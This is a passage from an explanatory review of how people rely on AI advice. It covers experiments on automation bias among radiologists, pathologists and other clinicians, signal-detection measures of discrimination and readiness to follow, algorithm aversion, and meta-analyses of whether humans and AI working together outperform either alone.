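People with AI answered more questions and got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed. They were also far more confident. In Study 2, when nobody was paid, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. When people were paid, it was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

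Paying participants helped only a little. In Study 2, payment reduced the number of questions on which people consulted the AI from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six. In Studies 3 and 4, it raised the rate of "I don't know" answers among people with AI by about six percentage points, but the rate remained far below that of people without AI. Paid participants with AI in Study 2 lost an average of about 6 cents per question, though they would have lost nothing by declining every question. Those without AI also answered too readily, but lost only about 1 cent per question.

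Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI reduces people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their ability to do so, because paid participants did better with the same advice. Payment might instead have prompted people to look up the answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. But searching is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in Studies 3 and 4 payment did not raise accuracy among people without AI, who had just as much reason to search.

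The researchers also argue that people could not have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know it was wrong. Some leading models were often right on five of the six questions, so people used to such models had reason to expect good answers. Someone who has just been handed an encyclopedia will also say "I don't know" less often, usually with good reason. The results show that people do not easily detect when a source fails on a particular kind of question. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers would fall as much if the advice were usually right.

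### Rates of following

Researchers report how often people follow correct outputs and how often they follow wrong ones, to distinguish good judgment from a habit of saying yes. Suppose a reviewer of the 170 flags in the thousand-case example accepts 90 percent of the 80 correct flags and 60 percent of the 90 wrong ones. The reviewer acts on 72 + 54 = 126 cases, of which 57 percent are true, and loses 8 true cases that the tool had flagged. The table compares this reviewer with a more cautious one and with the policy of accepting every flag.

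| Flags accepted | True cases acted on | False cases acted on | Share true | Loss if a miss costs 1,000 and a false alarm 100 | Loss if both cost 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 90 | 47% | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 90% of right, 60% of wrong | 72 | 54 | 57% | 13,400 | 6,200 |
| 70% of right, 30% of wrong | 56 | 27 | 67% | 26,700 | 5,100 |

The losses leave out the 20 true cases that the tool never flagged, which someone reviewing only flags cannot catch. Both reviewers can partly tell right flags from wrong ones. Each does better than someone who accepts every flag when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, but worse when a miss is ten times as bad.

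The two reviewers differ mainly in how ready they are to say yes. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions made under uncertainty, separates this readiness from discrimination. Let H be the share of right outputs that a person follows and F the share of wrong outputs. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Then

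discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

readiness to follow = [z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2.

The reviewer who accepts 90 percent of right flags and 60 percent of wrong ones has a discrimination of 1.03 and a readiness of 0.77. The reviewer who accepts 70 and 30 percent has a discrimination of 1.05 and a readiness of 0. A reviewer who accepted right and wrong flags at the same rate would have a discrimination of 0, whatever the rate.

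### Did the advice change the answer?

A person who follows an output might have given the same answer anyway. To separate agreement from influence, researchers use a judge-advisor procedure, in which participants answer a question, see advice and then answer again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used such a sequence. Nearly all of them studied novices, so they provide little evidence about professionals.

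The procedure makes two further measures possible. Relative reliance on AI is how often a person switches to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps the right answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Suppose someone starts out wrong on 40 questions where the AI is right, and corrects 28 of them. Their relative reliance on AI is 70 percent. If they also start out right on 10 questions where the AI is wrong, and keep their answer on 4, their relative self-reliance is 40 percent.

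When the AI is accurate, there are few cases in which to observe self-reliance, so estimates of it become unstable. Asking people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's output may make them more independent than they would be at work, where the output is often already on the screen.

### More information, more agreement

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows why it helps to separate discrimination from readiness. In the study, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right for 75 percent of the cars. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. A second also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, with an explanation for each of the three verdicts. A third group saw the separate verdicts without explanations, and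 a fourth saw an explanation without the separate verdicts.

The group with the fullest display was right more often than the group with only the overall verdict (66.9 percent compared with 61.8 percent). It followed more of the right advice (77.4 percent compared with 67.8 percent) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4 percent compared with 43.8 percent). The next table shows the results of applying the signal-detection formulas to these group averages and to those from Shaw and Nave's payment and feedback experiment.

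| Experiment and condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Used cars, fullest display | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Puzzles, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Puzzles, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | 0.81 |

Payment and feedback made people much better at telling right advice from wrong. The fuller display mostly made them readier to agree. Agreeing more often raised their accuracy because the AI was usually right. If people had followed right and wrong advice at the same rates but the AI had been right on fewer than about 47 percent of the cars, the fuller display would have lowered it. (The rates for puzzles cover only those on which people consulted the chatbot, so the two experiments are comparable in their changes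 but not in their levels.)

The drop in rejections of wrong advice across the four groups was small enough to be due to chance. But when Mishra and colleagues pooled the groups, people who saw the separate verdicts rejected wrong advice 35.8 percent of the time, compared with 41.9 percent for those who did not, a difference that chance would not readily explain.

The extra agreement came from cars on which the photograph and specification verdicts matched. The researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether the verdicts matched or not, so a match was no evidence that the AI was right. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change people's decisions. Agreement between two sources is often good evidence elsewhere, and the participants could not have known that it wasn't here.

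In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) found a similar effect when 348 people received advice from one, three or five AIs. Strong agreement among the AIs increased overreliance, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. Wide disagreement confused people and made their reliance less appropriate.

In the used-car study, overreliance was less common than underreliance. People accepted wrong advice in about 15 percent of all their decisions and rejected right advice in 20.8 percent. Every group scored below the 75 percent it would have reached by accepting every AI recommendation.

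## Experiments in which experts received wrong advice

The people who solved Shaw and Nave's puzzles or judged the prices of used cars had no special training for the task. A trained expert, such as a radiologist reading a mammogram, should be better able to notice that a computer's suggestion is wrong. Researchers have tested this mainly with clinicians, usually by giving them deliberately wrong advice.

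### Planted errors

Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, where lower categories mean a harmless finding and higher ones suggest cancer. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with what was presented as an AI system. The system was simulated, and the researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

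When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category for about 80 percent of the mammograms. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8 percent of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8 percent and the very experienced 45.5 percent. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the 11 inexperienced radiologists had read mammograms for an average of five months, the 11 moderately experienced ones for 13 months, and the five very experienced ones for almost 11 years.

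Nobody graded the mammograms without suggestions, so the study cannot show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got right alone. The inexperienced group's accuracy of 19.8 percent also doesn't mean that they followed 80.2 percent of the wrong suggestions, because the scale has several categories and a radiologist could choose a wrong one that differed from the suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct. A tool that errs 30 percent of the time would get ten in a row right only about 3 times in 100, so the radiologists had good reason to think this one was better than it was.

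Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, measured how well clinicians diagnosed patients without AI as well as with it. Their 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, as Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

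Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 percent. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps, which mark the areas of the X-ray that the model relied on. The biased model's heatmaps could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density in an elderly patient, which should have been a warning. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw them. The difference of 2.3 points between the two groups could be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The cases were written, so clinicians could not go back to the patient or order another test, as they could on a ward.

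In a study by Qazi and colleagues, physicians trained in AI literacy still scored lower when some of a language model's suggestions were wrong. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course. Each worked through six written cases and could consult the model's suggestions. One randomly chosen group received unaltered suggestions, while the other received suggestions with serious planted errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 percent on average and the second 73.3 percent. Because the second group received sound advice on half of its cases, the gap in the averages may understate the gap on the three cases with errors.

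José Daniel Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the trial had no comparison group of physicians who had not taken the course. The trial therefore shows that wrong advice could still mislead physicians after the course, but not whether they would have done worse without the course.

### Errors that a real model made

Researchers who plant errors in an AI's advice may choose different cases from those a real system would get wrong. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, avoided this by using a working model. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts assessed 20 images alone, then again at least two weeks later with the model's estimate on the screen. The model had learned from one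 set of breast cancer images, and the study added images from two other sources. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

A common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of that threshold as the true percentage. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7 percent), an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing a wrong estimate from the model. In another 29, a correct estimate from the model led an expert who had been wrong to correct their answer. By this count the model did slightly more harm than good, although it brought the experts' estimates closer to the true percentage on average. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with a ten-second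 limit.

Right estimates became wrong equally often with and without the time limit, 19 times each. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, however, averaging 27.8 points from the truth compared with 19.4 points without it. The experts also gave the model's figure more weight when they were short of time.

The model may not have caused all 38 of these changes. Experts' estimates of tumour cells vary widely, and no group repeated the task without AI. Some people's estimates would have crossed the 25 percent line on the second attempt anyway, in either direction.

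Another pathology trial found far fewer errors of this kind. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), four senior and four junior pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without a real AI tool, four weeks apart. Accuracy was worse with the AI in 32 observations (0.6 percent), and the pathologist switched from a right diagnosis to the tool's wrong one in only 12 (0.2 percent). In 81 other observations, the pathologist's diagnosis matched a wrong output but was also wrong without the AI. Counting all 93 matches as harm from the AI would overstate that harm almost eightfold.

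### An AI that steadily got worse

A tool can also start to fail after working well for a while. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated this with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had read that the AI was 96 percent accurate in earlier tests, but the researchers edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further clue to the malfunction.

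Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to listen and give their own classification first, and could then revise it. Schlicker and colleagues expected this second group to catch more of the AI's errors.

Accuracy across both groups fell from 81.5 percent on the first ten recordings to 58.3 percent on the last ten, where the AI was always wrong. There were only two possible answers, so every wrong answer on the last ten matched the AI's, and participants therefore agreed with it 41.7 percent of the time.

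The participants who judged first did worse at this stage than those who saw the recommendation first (52.1 compared with 64.6 percent), and barely better than the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. The initial classifications of those who judged first had not become measurably less accurate over the experiment, so some of them must have abandoned right answers after seeing the AI's recommendation. This is evidence against the hope that people will defend an answer they have committed to, but weaker evidence that judging first does harm. The difference between the groups changed over the four stages by more than chance would readily explain, but a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that a gap of 12.5 points at this stage would arise by chance about 9 times in 100. Over all 40 recordings, the groups did about equally well.

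After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5 percent) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 (37.5 percent) said they had noticed: ten of the 24 who saw the AI's advice first and eight of the 24 who made their own judgment first.

Participants should have been able to notice the AI's decline from how often they disagreed with it. A physician who is right 80 percent of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it on about three of the first ten recordings and eight of the last ten. Among participants who judged first, confidence in their initial classifications fell before trust in the AI did, although the accuracy of those classifications did not fall. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent accuracy led people to question their own hearing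 before they questioned the machine. On the last ten recordings, average trust was still 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 5, almost exactly neutral.

The participants were not specialists in this task. Nearly half reported no professional experience, few were cardiologists, and their average rating of their own skill at listening to hearts was in the middle of the scale. The AI also failed faster and more completely than most real systems would.

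### Why the rates differ

| Study | Participants | Wrong advice | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Planted in 12 of 40 cases, after 10 correct ones | Cases with correct advice | About 80% right with correct advice, 19.8% to 45.5% with wrong advice |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Biased model in 3 of 6 assisted cases | Cases without AI | Accuracy 11.3 points lower with the biased model |
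| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians trained in AI use | Planted in 3 of 6 cases | Physicians with sound advice | 73.3% compared with 84.9% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | A real model's errors, substantial on about half of the images | Same experts alone | 7% of all assisted estimates went from right to wrong |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model* | 8 pathologists | A real model's errors | Same pathologists without AI | 0.2% of observations went from right to wrong by adopting an error |
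| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 physicians and final-year students | Planted in 1, 4, 5 and 10 of each 10 cases | Earlier cases, and judging first | Accuracy fell from 81.5% to 58.3% |

The percentages in the last column do not measure the same thing. Dratsch and colleagues' figures for wrong advice cover only the cases in which the advice was wrong, while the 7 percent in *Stuck on Suggestions* is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the model was right. The link between the two kinds of figure is

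share of all cases turned from right to wrong = e × r × s,

where e is the share of cases with wrong advice, r is the share of those that the expert would get right alone, and s is the share of those in which the expert gives up the right answer. With e at 30 percent, r at 80 percent and s at 50 percent, the result is 12 percent. If the tool were wrong in only 3 percent of cases, the result would be 1.2 percent, even though the experts were just as easy to mislead.

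Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7 percent falls within the 6 to 11 percent that an earlier review found in other medical fields, and see this as a sign that automation bias is fairly stable across clinical settings. According to the formula, however, tools that err at different rates should produce different results even if doctors respond to them in the same way, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

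The difficulty of the cases affects r. A real model often errs on cases that are also hard for people, as the 81 shared errors in the lung trial illustrate. But an experimenter can plant an error in a case that most experts would have found easy, so the wrong advice can change more right answers to wrong ones.

What experts have experienced or read about a tool affects s. The radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues had just seen ten correct suggestions, and the participants in the heart-sound trial had read that the tool was 96 percent accurate. The value of s also depends on whether the expert can find the error in the available evidence. A clinician may know that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia but still not recognise from a coloured patch on an X-ray that the model has used it.

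Part of the overtrust in automated outputs may have little to do with computers. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Why none of these figures measures harm in practice

In most of these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a useful clinical tool's would be, because researchers need many errors to study how people respond to them. If clinicians responded as they did in Jabbour and colleagues' study, their average accuracy would fall by 4.2 points if half of all predictions came from the biased model, but rise by 2.2 points if one in 20 did. Accuracy on planted errors therefore cannot show whether assistance helps overall.

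A lower error rate would mean fewer bad decisions, but it might also make people easier to mislead when an error does occur. Someone who has seen a tool fail 12 times in an hour has more reason to be careful than someone who sees it fail once a month. On a ward, fatigue and competing tasks could add to this risk. But a doctor with a real patient has more at stake than a volunteer in a study, and usually has more information. Rosbach and colleagues' experts had no clinical information to go with their images, and the participants in the heart-sound trial could not examine anyone.

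The experiments also stopped at the experts' assessments, so they did not measure whether wrong assessments would have led to harm. A radiologist who grades a harmless finding too high may send a healthy woman for a biopsy, unless a second reader corrects the grade first. If a pathologist overestimates the share of tumour cells, a laboratory may run a genetic test on a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation that should have guided treatment.

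Evidence from real consultations is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a randomised trial, compared the notes of physicians whose consultations had a chatbot's help with the notes of physicians whose consultations did not. A program trained to distinguish the two sets did little better than chance, and diagnoses, tests ordered and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but it does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong. Such cases may have been too few to affect a comparison of all the notes.

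To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how often a deployed tool is wrong, what clinicians would have decided about the same patients without it, and what happened to those patients. The lung trial provides the second, for its own set of cases. All the studies tested clinicians, so they also provide little evidence about other experts, such as analysts working with an AI agent.

### What expertise protects against

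In the mammography study, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. They may have resisted the suggestions better or known the right category more often. The two groups scored nearly equally when the suggestion was correct, but this does not show which explanation is right, because a beginner who follows correct advice looks as skilled as an expert.

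A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), separated the two explanations by having nine readers assess the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in its wall. Without AI, inexperienced and very experienced readers each rated the vessels in these cases as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. With the AI's false alarms, that number fell to 7 for the inexperienced readers and stayed at 19 for the very experienced ones. In these cases, the groups differed more in how much the false alarms influenced them than in how they read the scans unaided. With so few readers, though, one or two cautious people could account for much of the result.

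Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, had 20 trainee radiologists read 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. In about half of the trainees' assessments, the estimate was far from the experts' view. The ten junior trainees recommended the right next step in 77.3 percent of cases when the estimate was sound and 45.3 percent when it was wrong. In cases of cancer, their accuracy fell from 92 to 48 percent. The ten senior trainees, who had all completed a period of training in breast imaging, were right in 90.7 percent of cases when the estimate was sound and 89.3 percent when it was wrong.

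The cases were written reports that already described the findings, so anyone who knew what the findings implied could check the AI's estimate against them. That is easier than spotting a faint abnormality in an image. Even the juniors were less confident in the AI's estimates when the estimates were wrong. Their median confidence fell from 4 to 3 out of 5, while the seniors' fell from 5 to 1.

Experience can also reduce the influence of good advice. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, experts moved less towards the model's estimate if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone. That measure combines right and wrong estimates, so these experts may only have been less willing to follow the model, not better at telling right estimates from wrong ones.

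Expertise seems to offer less protection when the system fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. Like most of the other studies, this one was small and contained an unusually high share of AI errors.

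In the heart-sound trial, too, neither work experience nor self-rated skill changed the results. Only 11 of the 48 participants were experienced physicians, and most of those worked outside cardiology, so the trial provides little evidence about cardiologists. It does suggest that general medical experience is a poor substitute for skill in the particular task. Even a specialist sees one case at a time, and may mistake a tool's growing number of errors for a run of difficult patients.

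Using the tool may also weaken the skill that protects an expert from wrong advice. Sánchez cites a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When they worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The patients or the season may also have changed, and three months is too short to tell whether any loss of skill would last.

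## When people reject good advice, and whether person and system do better together

Rejecting good advice arguably does more harm than following bad advice. If a system is right more often than its user on yes-or-no questions, it is also right in most of the cases where they disagree, so a user who habitually sides with their own judgment causes more mistakes than they prevent. Those mistakes are also harder to notice, because they rarely lead to an incident report.

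### Formulas against experts

The claim about accuracy is old. In the 1954 book that contains the broken-leg example, Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs a case, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the recorded facts. He found about 20 studies that had tested both, and in almost all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert.

In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies of health and human behaviour. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, while experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. One likely reason is that an expert may weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next, which a formula never does.

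In many of the studies, experts and formulas performed about equally well, so rejecting the formula would have done little harm. The studies also compared experts and formulas working separately, so they don't show whether an expert who sees the formula's answer does better than either alone.

### Aversion and appreciation

People often avoid a formula even when they have seen it do well. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this "algorithm aversion". Participants in their experiments chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not. This was true even when they had seen it beat the person.

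In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that participants moved further towards advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, an effect they called "algorithm appreciation". Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

The two findings are compatible. Logg and her colleagues mostly studied people who had not seen the algorithm fail and who could blend its advice with their own estimate, whereas Dietvorst and his colleagues made people choose one source or the other. Later work cited by Choi and colleagues found that people resisted algorithms less when they kept some control over the final decision. It is also reasonable to think less of a model after it errs, but people were wrong to forgive a human forecaster for larger errors.

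### Bail decisions and unmeasured aims

In a 2018 study of bail in New York City, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, then simulated releasing those with the lowest predicted risk. Their results suggest that this policy could cut pretrial crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. To get around the problem of selective labels, they compared strict judges with lenient ones.

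Critics object that judges may have aims the model does not measure. A judge who releases a fairly risky defendant may want to keep a parent with a child, or may worry more about violence than about missed hearings. An apparent prediction error could then be a deliberate choice. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several other aims, including preventing violent crime and avoiding racial disparities, and still found gains. They could not check aims that the records did not capture. Their figures also assume that the court always follows the model, but a judge who only sees a score can overrule it.

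### What it takes to beat both

Complementarity, which many researchers call synergy, means that a person and a system together do better than either would alone. With A for accuracy, the condition is

A(together) > the larger of A(person) and A(system).

Augmentation is the weaker condition that A(together) > A(person). A poor student who copies most of a good student's answers achieves augmentation without complementarity.

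Suppose a person and a system separately answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 15 | 7 |

The person alone scores 78 and the system alone 85. If the person keeps every answer on which the two agree, the joint score depends on how the person settles the 23 disagreements. Someone who always picked the right side would score 93, while someone who tossed a coin would average 81.5. The joint score is higher than the system's only if the person overrules more wrong answers than right ones. Overruling five wrong answers and three right ones gives 87. Overruling four wrong answers and five right ones gives 84, which is better than the person alone but worse than the system.

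A person and a system therefore do better together than either does alone only if they make different errors and someone can tell which of them is right. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgments may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. If the person were never right where the system was wrong, even perfect choices between their answers could not raise the joint score above 85.

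The table leaves out answers that a person and an AI can reach through conversation but that neither would have reached alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) estimates that people moved from a wrong answer to a right one on 25 percent of tasks with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and on 29 percent with the much larger GPT-4o. The pattern of answers did not fit people simply copying the AI. The small gap between the two models also suggests that the benefit depends on more than the AI's capability.

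### The average experiment

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. Both analyses report Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A g of 0.5 is usually considered medium, and a negative g means the combination did worse.

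| Person and AI together, compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone (2024) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone (2024) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better alone, decision tasks (2024) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better alone, creation tasks (2024) | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better alone, where the person was stronger (2024) | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
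| The better alone, where the AI was stronger (2024) | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person alone (2026) | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| The better of the two alone (2026) | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

AI usually helped people, but on average a person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced open-ended work such as a text or an image. Creation tasks showed a gain that could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

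The cases where the AI was stronger than the person, and the two together did worse than the AI alone, support the case against distrust. Anyone who accepted every output would match the AI exactly, so people who did worse must have rejected more of its right answers than they corrected of its wrong ones. They were underrelying on the AI, at least if every error counts the same.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment in which the AI was 73 percent accurate on two different tasks. People scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI at classifying birds. If they had chosen at random between their own answer and the AI's, they would have scored between 73 and 81 percent on the birds, so they must have had some ability to tell which was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people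 who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

"The better of the two" is a demanding standard, because an institution may not know beforehand whether the person or the AI will do better. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular tool. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task from the start. They showed a small gain that could be due to chance. Dividing the work was also associated with better results in the 2026 analysis.

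The 2026 comparison between person and AI together and the better of the two alone uses only 171 of 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated review. They included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models tested were probably much weaker than the best now available.

Participants may also have had too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session of 30 tasks and never told people whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. When the AI explained its answers and people received feedback, person and AI together tended to beat the better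 of the two alone (g = 0.30, though the interval includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse (g = −0.31). This makes sense, because people can't learn which explanations to believe without seeing the outcomes. But no study had varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

### Radiologists who knew something the AI did not

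*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) examined why people fail to benefit from a good system even when they have something to add. In the study, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities from chest X-rays. Sometimes they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had only the X-ray. Five specialists supplied the reference diagnoses.

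The AI ranked cases more accurately than 78 percent of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. The best possible combination of its estimates and theirs would have reached 0.88, so complementarity was possible. Clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4 percent closer to the reference diagnoses, so it gave them useful information the AI lacked. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved their estimates towards the AI's but, on average, no closer to the reference. Their estimates became more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when it was unsure.

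To find out why, the researchers fitted a model of how the radiologists updated their estimates:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × strength of the AI's evidence + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading.

Someone who combined the two perfectly would have b and d equal to 1, and would count only the evidence that the AI added to what they already knew. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.87, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. They also treated its output as independent of their own judgment, although both were based on the same X-ray.

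Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition, and for one patient a radiologist estimates a 40 percent chance of it while the AI estimates 30 percent. Taken alone, the AI's estimate is evidence for the condition, because it is three times the usual rate. But it is based on the same image the radiologist saw and is lower than the radiologist's estimate, so the right response may be for the radiologist to lower their own. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence will instead raise their own, to about 50 percent with the values of b and d above (leaving out the model's constant term).

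Giving the AI too little weight can't make a decision worse than having no AI, because the person still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. But a person who ignores the overlap may move in the wrong direction and end up with a worse decision. The researchers estimated that radiologists moved in the wrong direction in 21.5 percent of assessments, and the AI's help did make them less accurate in those cases.

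Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output. But the specialists' majority view can be wrong, and the AI dates from 2019. A newer system that could also read the clinical history would leave radiologists with less to add.

Doctors sometimes change their minds when given advice. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain and let them revise their answers after advice from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 percent among those who saw a white man and from 63 to 80 percent among those who saw a Black woman. The study had no comparison group that revised its answers without GPT-4, so some of the gain may have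 come from thinking again. Goh and colleagues also cite two earlier trials in which physicians with a language model did no better than the model alone.

### An AI that checks the notes in Nairobi

A trial in Kenya provides evidence from real patients, which is rarer. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed largely by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior doctor to ask. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read an officer's notes during the visit and warn of possible mistakes. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes an officer who thought that a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a murmur that led to the diagnosis of a heart defect.

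An earlier study by OpenAI and Penda Health covered nearly 40,000 visits. It found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, according to Devex, a global development news organisation. These figures measure clinicians' errors, not whether patients recovered.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI decision support tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits more often judged the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for each. NIHR Birmingham BRC announced the paper on 26 June 2026 in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions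 in real-world primary care trial*.

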